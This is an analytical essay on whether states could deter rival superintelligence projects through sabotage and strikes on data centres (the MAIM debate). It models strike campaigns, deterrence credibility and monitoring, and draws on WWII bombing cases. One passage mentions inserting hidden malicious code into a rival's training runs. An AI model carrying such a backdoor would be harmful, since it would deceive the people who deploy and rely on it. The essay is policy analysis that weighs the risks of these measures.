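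Tan calls the range of values in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". It widens as R grows, because a larger catastrophe makes deploying worse for a state without making following the better choice. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a more destructive war gives a state more reason to refrain from a first strike, because a state that refrains can expect to survive if both sides are able to retaliate.

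The pressure to deploy first is even stronger if each state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, because each then also wants to prevent a worse catastrophe. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster might speed up the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing to share the prize.

These results depend on what happens if a state waits. Tan compares leading with following, which makes sense if the rival is about to deploy. If both states could wait, neither would have to accept the follower's loss of 150. In a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), mutual restraint can last if the danger of misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan responds that states in that model are still deciding whether to race, whereas Tan's model starts with the race under way. But a race under way can still slow down, particularly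 if neither side is close to winning.

Tan's follower can do nothing about the danger, so the size of the catastrophe, R, doesn't affect its choice. R could matter to a follower with missiles, which might be able to reduce the danger. If a strike cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 40%, it would reduce the follower's expected loss by 30 when R is 300, and by 60 when R is 600. The follower may therefore decide to attack because of a danger that doesn't restrain the leader. This assumes that the follower doesn't then deploy an equally unsafe system of its own.

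Tan expects monitoring to help early in the race and possibly to hurt near the end. A state that can verify that its rival is years from deployment can take the time to work on safety. A state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence, or decide that this is its last chance to bomb the rival's data centres.

### If the lead is temporary

The delay model assumes that the attacker's losses last for ever. Suppose instead that they stop when the attacker develops the same capability, two years after the rival would have. Even permanently ending the rival's programme is then worth only 18 to the attacker, so a war in which it would lose 170 makes no sense.

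A limited strike can still be worthwhile if the attacker's own work continues on schedule. A three-year delay outlasts the rival's two-year lead, so the attacker loses 10 by striking but avoids the whole loss of 18. However, the attacker has then overtaken the rival, which gives the rival the same reason to strike back.

If retaliation delays the attacker's programme by the same amount, the attacker will still be two years behind, so the strike only postpones the two bad years. That postponement is worth 2.5 for a three-year delay and 4 for a five-year one, both well below what the attacker loses by striking.

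Impatience similarly weakens the case for war. At a discount rate of 0.2, a permanent end to the programme is worth 41 rather than 190, even if the losses it prevents would have lasted for ever. Delays lose less of their value, with a three-year delay worth 18.5 and a five-year delay worth 26. A leader who thinks mainly about the next few years may therefore order a limited strike but reject a war.

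### Using the time for a settlement or safety work

A short delay can be worth much more if it leads to a lasting solution. The half-year delay in the example is worth only 4.7 by itself. If it also added three percentage points to the chance of a settlement that removed the remaining losses, the strike's benefit would just equal its harm of 10. Supporters of a strike could easily claim so small an improvement, and the claim would be very hard to check. The three points would have to come on top of the chance of a settlement without an attack, and bombing usually makes negotiations harder.

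Bas and Coe also find that states can reach a deal to stop a nuclear programme only if damaging conflict would follow without one. Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success. A late deal has to offer more to the state with the programme, so if that state expects one, it may refuse an early deal and keep building.

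If AI programmes follow the same pattern, a strike could hurt diplomacy by pushing a nearly finished programme back to the middle, where Bas and Coe consider a deal least likely. Delay alone also leaves the commitment problem in place, since the rival will still gain the same power later. The two sides would have to use the time to set up inspections, share the benefits of AI or find some other way to make their promises credible.

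Safety research might benefit more directly. Tan assumes that the probability of safe AI after τ years of research is

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is the rate of learning. With λ = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, three extra years raise the probability from 33% to 63% if developers have already done two years of work. If they have already done ten, the same delay raises it only from 86% to 93%. These gains also require the developers to spend the time on safety. A country that has just lost its best data centre may well cut safety testing to catch up.

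### If the strike speeds the rival up

A rival may respond with a crash programme. Suppose a strike destroys chips that take nine months to replace, but the rival's government then gives its developers enough money and computing capacity to save 15 months. The rival finishes six months earlier than it would have without the strike, and the attacker is 4.8 worse off before counting the cost of the strike.

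Even the ability to attack could encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a Chicago Policy Review summary of Bas and Coe's work on preventive war, reports that sabotage, better intelligence and better means of preventive attack may discourage one state from seeking nuclear weapons but unintentionally encourage another.

A strike may also make the rival more hostile in how it uses its AI, which could raise the attacker's yearly loss from 10 to 12 once the programme succeeds. Without a strike, the present value of the total loss is 190. With a strike that delays the rival by three years, it is about 196, so the strike leaves the attacker worse off. A 16% rise in the yearly loss is enough to cancel the benefit of a three-year delay, and a 2.5% rise is enough to cancel the benefit of a half-year delay.

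## Would a rival believe the threat, and would it hold back?

A government that thinks a strike worthwhile may never need to launch one if the threat alone makes its rival hold back. For the threat to work, the rival must know what would provoke an attack and believe that the attacker could strike in time. The rival must also believe that the attacker would strike despite the likely retaliation, and that holding back would keep the rival safe.

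Critics of MAIM doubt all four. One of the most systematic critiques comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with airstrikes on data centres that violated it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) accepts that states won't sit idly by while a rival builds superintelligence, but it argues that MAIM as proposed is unlikely to be effective or stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer several of the critics. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.)

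### A line that both sides can see

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems does the research to design the next generation without human help. MIRI objects that this line comes too late. A developer could switch AI systems from writing ordinary software to doing AI research almost at once, which would leave a rival little time to notice and respond. An earlier line, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would also be hard to draw. A model that is better at general programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training.

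A rival might also approach the line in small steps. If AI does 60% of the work in its laboratories this month and 62% next month, neither level is an obvious reason to start a conflict. Wildeford and Delaney, who have both worked at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without an exact trigger. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested that limit by taking down the American power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds the example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to open fire, but it would probably be bolder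 if it knew none would.

These examples show that the threshold for a response can be vague. But a blackout or an intruding jet is easy to see, while a laboratory that hands its research over to AI may look the same from outside as before. The power grid may also have survived because no state had a good reason to attack it.

An explicit red line can make a threat more believable, but it also lets an opponent go right up to the line safely, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller notes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, and Mueller says the past decade offers many examples of American and Russian leaders who didn't follow through on red-line threats.

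AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, focuses on what a rival can observe. It identifies four difficulties:

- Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones.
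- Progress may come in bursts that are over before a rival understands them.
- Intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some of them spread over several sites.
- Spies who check a rival's progress can also steal its secrets, so the watching itself raises tension.

It is dangerous to overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

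Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't make the threat more effective, because a rival has little reason to fear a response to something nobody can observe. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, while one critic fears it could take only days or weeks. This disagreement is about facts, and no one has yet observed a full recursion.

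Inspections would help, and MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because the threatening state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. That state could instead threaten assets unrelated to any dangerous project until its rival lets inspectors in, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see both, so this would probably do more to solve the monitoring problem than any refinement of the recursion line. But states would have to forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the demand would be compellence, since large data centres already exist.

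It isn't clear whether a slower race would be easier to monitor safely. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about this in their chapters of the collection edited at RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, a threat that slows AI without making it more transparent prolongs the most dangerous period.

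### The means to strike in time

In March 2025 RAND published *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a critical commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. One of its main objections, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker would need to hit that many only to cripple a whole industry. It could interrupt one training run by hitting one site, but the developer might then continue somewhere else.

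MIRI doubts that subtler methods would do much better. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier copy. Malware that destroys hardware has limits too. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of its potential targets. AI chips have different owners and run in different kinds of systems, and an operator who noticed an attack could turn off the power.

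MIRI's essay also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, and players in a game don't face real missiles or voters. Still, the result fits the estimates of rebuilding time better than the idea that sabotage would reliably keep a project from finishing.

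Hendrycks and Khoja point to the poor security at most AI laboratories and to the fragile supply chain for chips, which a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting against these weaknesses would take time and money that the rival would rather spend on AI. They also argue that MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful, because threats could push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods and make it pay for protection even if no attack came.

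This reply lowers the standard of success, because under the original proposal, rivals would stop such a project before it was finished. A threat that only makes the project slower and more expensive could be good policy, but it is a much weaker deterrent.

An attacker needs enough time as well as enough firepower. If a recursion takes six months, and the attacker needs two months to be sure it is happening and another month for its government to decide, the attacker has three months left to act. If the recursion takes only six weeks, it will finish before the attacker is sure it is happening.

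### The will to accept retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with the threat is that even a government with the right weapons may be afraid to use them. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and a missile attack on a data centre would probably provoke the country more. Chinese leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. An attack would also break a strong norm, since most people regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

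Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt. They argue that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments may come to see sabotage as self-defence if they think superintelligence threatens their survival. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation in the way nuclear deterrence does, because the sabotage comes before the rival can use its AI.

The second point is correct, but it doesn't answer Wildeford and Delaney, who worry that the *victim* of the sabotage will retaliate and that the attacker knows this. The argument about norms is better, but it describes attitudes governments might adopt later. A state making its threat today has to convince a rival that it already holds those attitudes.

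How much a state would risk depends on what it thinks it could lose. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a rival with well-prepared nuclear forces. Submarines and mobile launchers can hide or move unpredictably, and even a near-perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city. If leaders share this view, they have less reason to start a war over AI. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely behind the United States, believing it will be better at putting the technology to use.

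Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state can seize control. He reports that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts don't see a decisive disadvantage approaching. But Mazarr concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs matter more than reality. A government could therefore go to war over AI even if it was wrong about how powerful AI is.

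A state can show that its threat is serious by starting with small attacks. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so the United States might take a new one for a bluff. A cyberattack followed by minor physical sabotage would be harder to dismiss. Each step also gives the target time to back down, though the target can use that time to prepare for the next attack.

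### Safety for a rival that complies

A threat to attack a rival unless it stops works only if stopping prevents the attack. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American AI while rushing ahead with its own. The United States would be more willing to slow down if China did too, and China might well agree to that if it were worried enough to attack.

The state making the threat may also want assurances. Delaney considers whether the United States could promise not to use a decisive advantage to overthrow China's government. It might write this rule into its AI's instructions and require the AI to block any attempt to build a successor without the rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would constrain itself that much. Without some such constraint, the promise would raise the commitment problem again.

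Inspections could reassure both sides, but inspectors who confirm that a data centre is harmless also learn how to attack it, and perhaps some commercial secrets. In the final chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely mixed that verification would require extensive access to a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify.

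Mueller says that inducements work best if the benefits keep coming and depend on good behaviour. For example, regular access to foreign chips gives a state more reason to keep a bargain than a single payment would. He also points out that a state has to choose between protecting its AI as well as possible and leaving it exposed to reassure its rival.

A state also has less reason to stop a dangerous project if it fears that its rival will mistake an ordinary data centre for one and attack anyway. Better monitoring therefore strengthens the threat by making an attack on a dangerous project more likely and an attack on a harmless one less likely.

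### Facts, values and definitions

Many of these disputes are about facts. Delaney reduces the argument for MAIM to three claims and gives each a rough probability:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China attacks or sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
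| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to the inputs, since three probabilities of 80% would give 51% and three of 50% would give 12.5%. The inputs are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a conclusion can be unlikely even if each step is more likely than not. Delaney also takes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. He thinks that whether the arrangement would then last for years depends mostly on verification.

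People who agreed on all these numbers could still disagree about whether MAIM is desirable. Delaney compares a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a joint slowdown by the United States and China, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. The choice among them depends on how bad the war would be, how one values a future that China helps to shape, and how far extra time would improve the odds of making superintelligence safe.

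These judgements lead to opposite policies. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might want the United States to leave its AI companies somewhat vulnerable to foreign hackers, so that China could observe them and wouldn't need missiles to stop them. Someone who prefers the race would want stronger security and a firm promise of severe retaliation. Both could support research on verification and AI safety.

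Other disagreements are partly about wording. Wildeford and Delaney criticize the original proposal for not separating its claim that states will behave this way from its claim that they should. They also list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as clear attribution and a retaliatory force that survives a first strike, and find that most are absent or doubtful in AI sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong standard for MAIM, which they compare to efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison answers the objection about surviving a first strike, but a threat to stop a programme still needs a visible trigger and a good chance of success.

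The RAND commentary calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. A threat can be both coercive and defensive, so the disagreement is about whether such coercion is justified.

### How much restraint can a threatened delay buy?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND commentary's objection that a state would lose essentially as much by stopping AI development as by suffering the attack, because either way it loses the programme. The objection matters especially for attacks that only delay. A rival that can rebuild would lose some months to an attack but the whole programme by obeying a demand to stop permanently, so it has even less reason to comply than the commentary suggests.

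Suppose that an attack would cost the target L months of progress, including extra months to represent its other losses, such as wrecked buildings and the danger of war. The target thinks the chance of an attack is q if it carries on and a if it complies. If complying costs it H months, it should comply when

(q − a)L > H.

A target might expect a strike to set it back nine months and cause other losses it considers as bad as a further three months' delay. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack if it refuses to pause, and none if it complies, it would accept a pause of up to six months. If it sees a 20% chance of an attack even after complying, it would accept only 3.6 months. Even if it were sure that refusing would bring an attack and complying would prevent one, it would accept at most 12 months, so a threat of this size would not persuade it to give up AI permanently.

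The threatener could ask for less, such as a ban on fully automated research. This might delay the target by only a few months if it could keep improving its AI by other means. The formula therefore favours Hendrycks and Khoja's more modest hope of steering a rival away from the most dangerous methods over any attempt to end its programme. But if fully automated research would save the target several years over safer methods, it might refuse even this demand.

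The threatener could also promise a more destructive attack, but the target may not believe it. Delaney lists possible attacks, from hacking and unattributed sabotage through missile strikes to nuclear detonations that would destroy electronics across a continent, and expects their likelihood to fall steeply as they get worse. The following numbers are invented to show the effect, on the assumption that a target which complies is safe:

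| Threat | Months the target would lose | Chance of attack, in the target's view | Longest pause the threat can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on one training run | 1 | 80% | 0.8 months |
| Missile strike on the largest sites | 6 | 30% | 1.8 months |
| Campaign against many sites and chip factories | 24 | 5% | 1.2 months |

In this example, the missile strike is the strongest threat, because the cyberattack does too little damage and the campaign is too hard to believe. If the target thought the missile strike only 10% likely, threatening it would gain less time than threatening the cyberattack. Each of the three threats gains less than two months.

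Nuclear threats avoid this difficulty because, as Mueller notes, even a small chance of catastrophic loss makes leaders careful. Losing a year of AI development is not catastrophic by itself, so leaders can easily accept a small chance of it. The target will be really frightened only if it fears the war that might follow a strike. But the attacker fears that war too, which makes its threat less believable.

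MIRI reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Sabotage probably can't guarantee that a project fails, so the threatener will be tempted to attack targets unrelated to AI as well. Deterrence by denial then becomes deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

In a close race, however, a target that led by six months (roughly the American lead over China that Wildeford and Delaney described in 2025) would fall three months behind after a nine-month setback. If it believes that second place means subjugation, it will fear the strike far more than a nine-month delay alone would justify. But it will also suspect that the threatener just wants to overtake it, and may expect an attack even if it complies. The threat is therefore strongest only if the threatener slows down too.

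### Threats that the attacker cannot reveal

Covert attacks are also hard to use as threats. Suppose a state has hidden malware in the cooling system of its rival's largest data centre. The rival can't take the malware into account unless it knows about it, but if the state reveals it, the rival's engineers will look for it and remove it. Missiles are much better suited to threats, because a state can display them without making them useless.

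A state can partly avoid this by showing that it has a general ability to attack while hiding the details. For example, it might briefly shut down an unimportant data centre and leave the rival unsure what else the state could reach. But the demonstration uses up one method and encourages the rival to improve its security everywhere. The threat weakens over time unless the attacker finds new weaknesses as fast as the rival fixes the old ones.

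Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or bluff by claiming to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own models with military tasks. It can't easily prove that a model is free of such code, so even a false claim might lead to months of checking.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim doesn't know who did it, because the risk of losing a project discourages investment in it. This is plausible as long as the victim recognises the sabotage. If a corrupted training run looks like an ordinary failure, as the original MAIM proposal suggests it might, the attacker gains time but doesn't deter the victim. An attacker that wants specific concessions must also let the victim know whom to negotiate with, which makes the attack harder to deny.

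### How the target might respond

Even a target that believes the threat doesn't have to give in. It is most likely to slow down if the demand is modest, the threatener accepts similar limits and neither side is about to win. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race between them.

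A threat of sabotage can change this. Suppose successful sabotage reduces a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. If sabotage is more than 50% likely to succeed, racing alone is worth less than 3 on average, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, since 2 is better than 0. The threat therefore makes mutual restraint possible but not certain. *Against racing to AGI* warns that only the order of its payoffs matters, so the 50% threshold is just an illustration.

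*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence and cooperation as ways to influence whether a rival races at all. It counts a state as racing if its main aim in developing frontier AI is to do so before anyone else. A state can stop racing and still develop AI at a more careful pace. Such deterrence would slow progress without halting it, which is also about the most that a threatened delay could achieve.

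Negotiation becomes more attractive if each side can check that the other is keeping its promises. Domestic politics may hinder an agreement, since opponents will call any deal made under threat a surrender. Delaney suggests that an American government could avoid this charge by citing its own worries about safety. A government with little control over its AI companies would also find it harder to keep its promises.

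A state has more reason to hide its AI programme if the programme can do without giant data centres, or if outsiders can't tell what happens inside them. AI Frontiers predicts that a threatened state would increase secrecy and counterespionage, and perhaps spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. This may prevent a strike for a while, but if the threatener discovers the deception, it will probably assume the worst about everything it can't see.

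A rich state with time to spare may prefer to protect its programme. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI infrastructure, conceals its progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines. If a rival hardened its sites and refused inspections, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of hostile intent. That inference is hasty, since a state might build strong defences simply because another state has threatened to bomb it.

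Some RAND researchers recommend protecting AI systems to promote stability. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while the United States disperses and defends its own systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want an AI industry that can survive attacks and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. These measures would reduce the temptation to strike, but they do nothing to slow AI down, so they won't satisfy anyone who thinks speed is the main danger.

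Finally, the target could rush to finish before the attack. According to Mazarr, a state that reaches superintelligence first could prevent the attack. Rushing is most tempting if the target is nearly finished and its rival needs time to prepare. Suppose the target could finish in eight months at its normal pace or in five by neglecting safety, and expects an attack in six. The threat then gives it a reason to neglect safety. The attacker would have to strike within five months, and might do so on weaker evidence. The RAND commentary predicts a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides watching for signs that the other is about to move.

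## Can repeated or limited strikes hold a programme back?

A state whose threats have failed can carry one out on a small scale. It might hit a single data centre and see whether its rival stops, or strike every few months to destroy whatever the rival has rebuilt. A single strike is a warning, so it fails if the rival carries on. Repeated strikes can work even if the rival never gives in, but the attacker has to keep finding the new capacity and avoid a larger war.

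### One strike as a warning

Losing one large training site would probably delay a great power by only weeks or months, so the value of a warning strike depends almost entirely on what the rival concludes from it. American commentators argued about this in early 2018, when some discussed a "bloody nose" strike on North Korea. War on the Rocks described the idea as doing enough damage to make Kim Jong Un yield, but not so much that he feared for his regime.

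Jervis (2018), in *Unpacking a US Decision to Use Force Against North Korea*, distinguishes brute force, which achieves its aim through destruction, from coercion, which aims to change the adversary's decisions. In coercion, the targets the attacker has spared matter most, because the adversary can still lose them. A state that bombs one of its rival's five largest training sites shows that it is willing to use force, and the rival still has four sites to lose. By sparing the power grid and the government, the attacker can also suggest that it only wants to stop an AI project.

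The rival must also believe that stopping will keep it safe. Jervis thinks this assurance is often harder to make credible than the threat of more strikes, especially to a government that expects the attacker to remain hostile either way. The threat can also fail if a strike causes so much outrage, in the attacker's own country or abroad, that the rival doubts the attacker could strike again.

A target that expected a heavier attack may mistake restraint for weakness. If an attacker threatens for months to cripple a country's AI industry and then destroys one data centre, that country's government may conclude that the attacker is afraid to go further. The same strike would alarm a government that had expected at most a cyberattack. Threats of severe damage therefore make a later limited strike less intimidating.

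The target may also see the strike as the start of a war. An attacker that sends aircraft over a defended country will usually want to destroy its air defences first, and Jervis notes that this may rule out some limited strikes. The National Interest's *Understanding the Case for a Strike on North Korea* goes further and argues that the way American forces usually begin an attack makes it almost impossible to communicate limited aims. *After the First Shots* predicts that North Korean officials would see large conventional strikes on political, command and weapons targets as the start of a campaign to destroy the regime, and would respond with limited nuclear attacks. A few long-range missiles aimed at a remote data centre would be easier to recognise as limited, as long as the attacker left the defences around it alone.

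Attackers can badly misjudge how a target will respond. Jervis notes that Japan expected the United States to concede control of the Western Pacific after the attack on Pearl Harbor. American leaders never considered conceding and fought an unlimited war instead.

What the attacker says during the strike can reduce the danger. It might demand that the rival abandon one training run, admit inspectors or merely refrain from retaliating. It can also threaten a much harsher attack if the rival hits back. A clear threat deters better than a vague one, but if the rival retaliates anyway, the attacker will find it hard not to follow through. Jervis suggests that a rival might be more willing to negotiate after some limited retaliation, since it would have shown that it wasn't powerless. Negotiating at that point is much harder if the attacker has promised to punish any retaliation.

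### A campaign to keep capacity down

A simple model shows what a campaign would involve. Each strike cuts the rival's computing capacity to zero, and the rival then rebuilds at a steady rate over R months, the rebuild time. If strikes come every t months and t is less than R, capacity climbs from zero to t/R before the next strike, so

average capacity = t/(2R).

If t is longer than R, the rival recovers completely and stays at full capacity until the next strike. Its average capacity is then 1 − R/(2t).

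Each strike might also start a general war. If every strike has the same chance p of doing so, regardless of what happened before, the chance that at least one of n strikes starts a war is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table covers three years, with a rebuild time of 12 months and an invented risk of 5% per strike.

| Time between strikes | Strikes in three years | Average capacity | Capacity just before a strike | Chance of general war |
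|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36 | 4% | 8% | 84% |
| 3 months | 12 | 12.5% | 25% | 46% |
| 6 months | 6 | 25% | 50% | 26% |
| 12 months | 3 | 50% | 100% | 14% |

Strikes every three months remove seven-eighths of the rival's capacity but carry a nearly even chance of general war. Yearly strikes are much safer but let the rival do half the computing it would otherwise have done.

For a single training run, the rival's capacity just before a strike may matter more than its average capacity. Suppose the run needs half the rival's full capacity for three months. The rival can start it six months after a strike and finish it nine months after the strike, so the attacker has to strike slightly more often than every nine months to interrupt it. Even then, the developers could resume from a saved copy after rebuilding, so the strikes would only delay the run.

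The model also treats full capacity as fixed, whereas AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the rival's deliveries of new chips grew at that rate, strikes every three months would leave it with an average of 12.5% of its original capacity in the first year, 31% in the second and 78% in the third. That is still far less than it would have had in peacetime, but to hold it at 12.5% in the third year, the attacker would have to strike about twice a month. The success of a campaign therefore depends heavily on cutting off the supply of chips as well.

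### Hardening, faster rebuilding and poorer intelligence

A rival under repeated attack will try to lose less in each strike and rebuild faster. If it cuts its rebuild time from twelve months to six, strikes every three months leave it with 25% of its capacity on average rather than 12.5%. The attacker would have to strike twice as often to restore the original effect.

Burying some of the chips limits how far any campaign of strikes can reduce a rival's computing capacity. If a fifth of that capacity is out of reach, the rival's average capacity can't fall below 20% of its full level, however often the attacker strikes.

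The attacker may also fail to find everything. If each strike destroys only a fraction f of the capacity that exists at the time, and the rival never fully recovers between strikes, average capacity settles at

(t/R)(1/f − 1/2).

If an attacker strikes every three months but finds only half the rival's capacity each time, the rival is left with 37.5%, three times as much as if the attacker found everything.

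| Change in the rival's position | Average with strikes every 3 months | Average with yearly strikes | Interval needed to hold it at 12.5% | Chance of war over three years at that interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% | 3 months | 46% |
| Rebuilds in 6 months | 25% | 75% | 6 weeks | 71% |
| A fifth of capacity out of reach | 30% | 60% | Impossible | – |
| Each strike destroys half | 37.5% | 87.5% | 1 month | 84% |

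The attacker's intelligence about its rival will probably get worse as a campaign goes on. The first strike can hit large, easily spotted sites, but afterwards the rival has a strong reason to hide its new chips in small or ordinary-looking buildings. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a standoff based on sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep advanced AI from non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage one another's work. A government that has just lost its best data centre is unlikely to leave its security that weak.

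Poor intelligence can also make each strike more dangerous. An attacker guessing at targets may hit a hospital's computers or a military command system by mistake. If the risk of war per strike rises from 5% to 10%, the chance of war over three years of quarterly strikes rises from 46% to 72%.

### Is every strike equally risky?

These totals assume that the risk from each strike is independent of how the rival responded to earlier ones, which is unlikely. The attacker may be unsure what kind of rival it faces. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival would never go to war over its data centres, and a 50% chance that each strike has a 10% risk of provoking war. The first strike still carries a 5% risk, but the total for 12 strikes is 36% rather than 46%, because each strike that passes without war makes it more likely that the rival would never go to war over its data centres.

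Anger or fear may also build up with each strike. If the risk of war starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per strike, 12 strikes carry a total risk of 74%. The total for yearly strikes stays between 14% and 17% under all of these assumptions. An attacker who plans to strike often therefore needs to know much more about how the rival will react than one who plans to strike yearly.

Jervis thinks force can either strengthen or weaken a state's will to resist. Some governments will comply once they have resisted enough to satisfy their honour, while others fear that any concession will bring new demands. An attacker that has carried out several strikes without retaliation can't easily tell whether its rival has accepted them or is preparing a larger response.

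### Schweinfurt and Leuna

Two bombing campaigns against Germany show that the effect of strikes depends heavily on whether the attacker can keep repeating them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official inquiry that inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, examined both.

About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers severely damaged the plants, and their September output fell to 35% of its earlier level. But the attackers lost 36 planes. On 14 October, 228 bombers attacked the plants again, flying beyond the range of their fighter escort. German defences shot down 62 and damaged 138. The US air force couldn't sustain such losses and didn't attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

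Germany used the pause to recover. The government gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials, and he began dispersing the industry. Manufacturers drew on their stocks of bearings and redesigned equipment to use other types. Many machine tools had also survived inside wrecked buildings. Despite further raids, output had returned to its old level by autumn 1944, and the Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

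The campaign against synthetic fuel plants began in May 1944, after long-range escort fighters had greatly weakened German air defence. Bombers could now return soon after repair crews had restarted a plant. Monthly output fell from 316,000 tons before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 workers to repairs, dispersal and underground construction, but the plants were too large and complex to disperse easily.

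Leuna, the largest plant, repeatedly recovered and lost its output again:

| Attacks on Leuna | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | Partly running again in about 10 days |
| 28 May | Restarted on 3 June and reached 75% of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | Restarted after 2 days and reached 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | Restarted after 3 days and reached 35% by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, then five attacks up to 7 October | Closed until 14 October |
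| A small raid on 2 November | Reached 28% by 20 November |
| Six heavy attacks in November and December, mostly in bad weather | Ran at 15% from January until nearly the end of the war |

From the first attack to the end of the war, Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity, less than the simple model would predict. In July, crews were repairing the plant fast enough to restore full output in about three weeks. At that pace, 22 attacks in roughly a year, or one every 16 or 17 days, would have left average output at nearly 40%. But later repairs took much longer. After the attack of 7 October, Leuna needed six weeks to reach even 28%. Damage had probably accumulated, and spare parts may have run short. A long campaign may therefore lengthen the rebuild time, which the model assumes is constant.

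A giant AI data centre is as conspicuous as Leuna and hard to replace quickly, but its owner can spread new chips among smaller buildings, as the bearing makers did with their machines. The Survey's finding about machine tools also suggests that aerial photographs can overstate the damage from a strike, because equipment under a collapsed roof may still be repairable.

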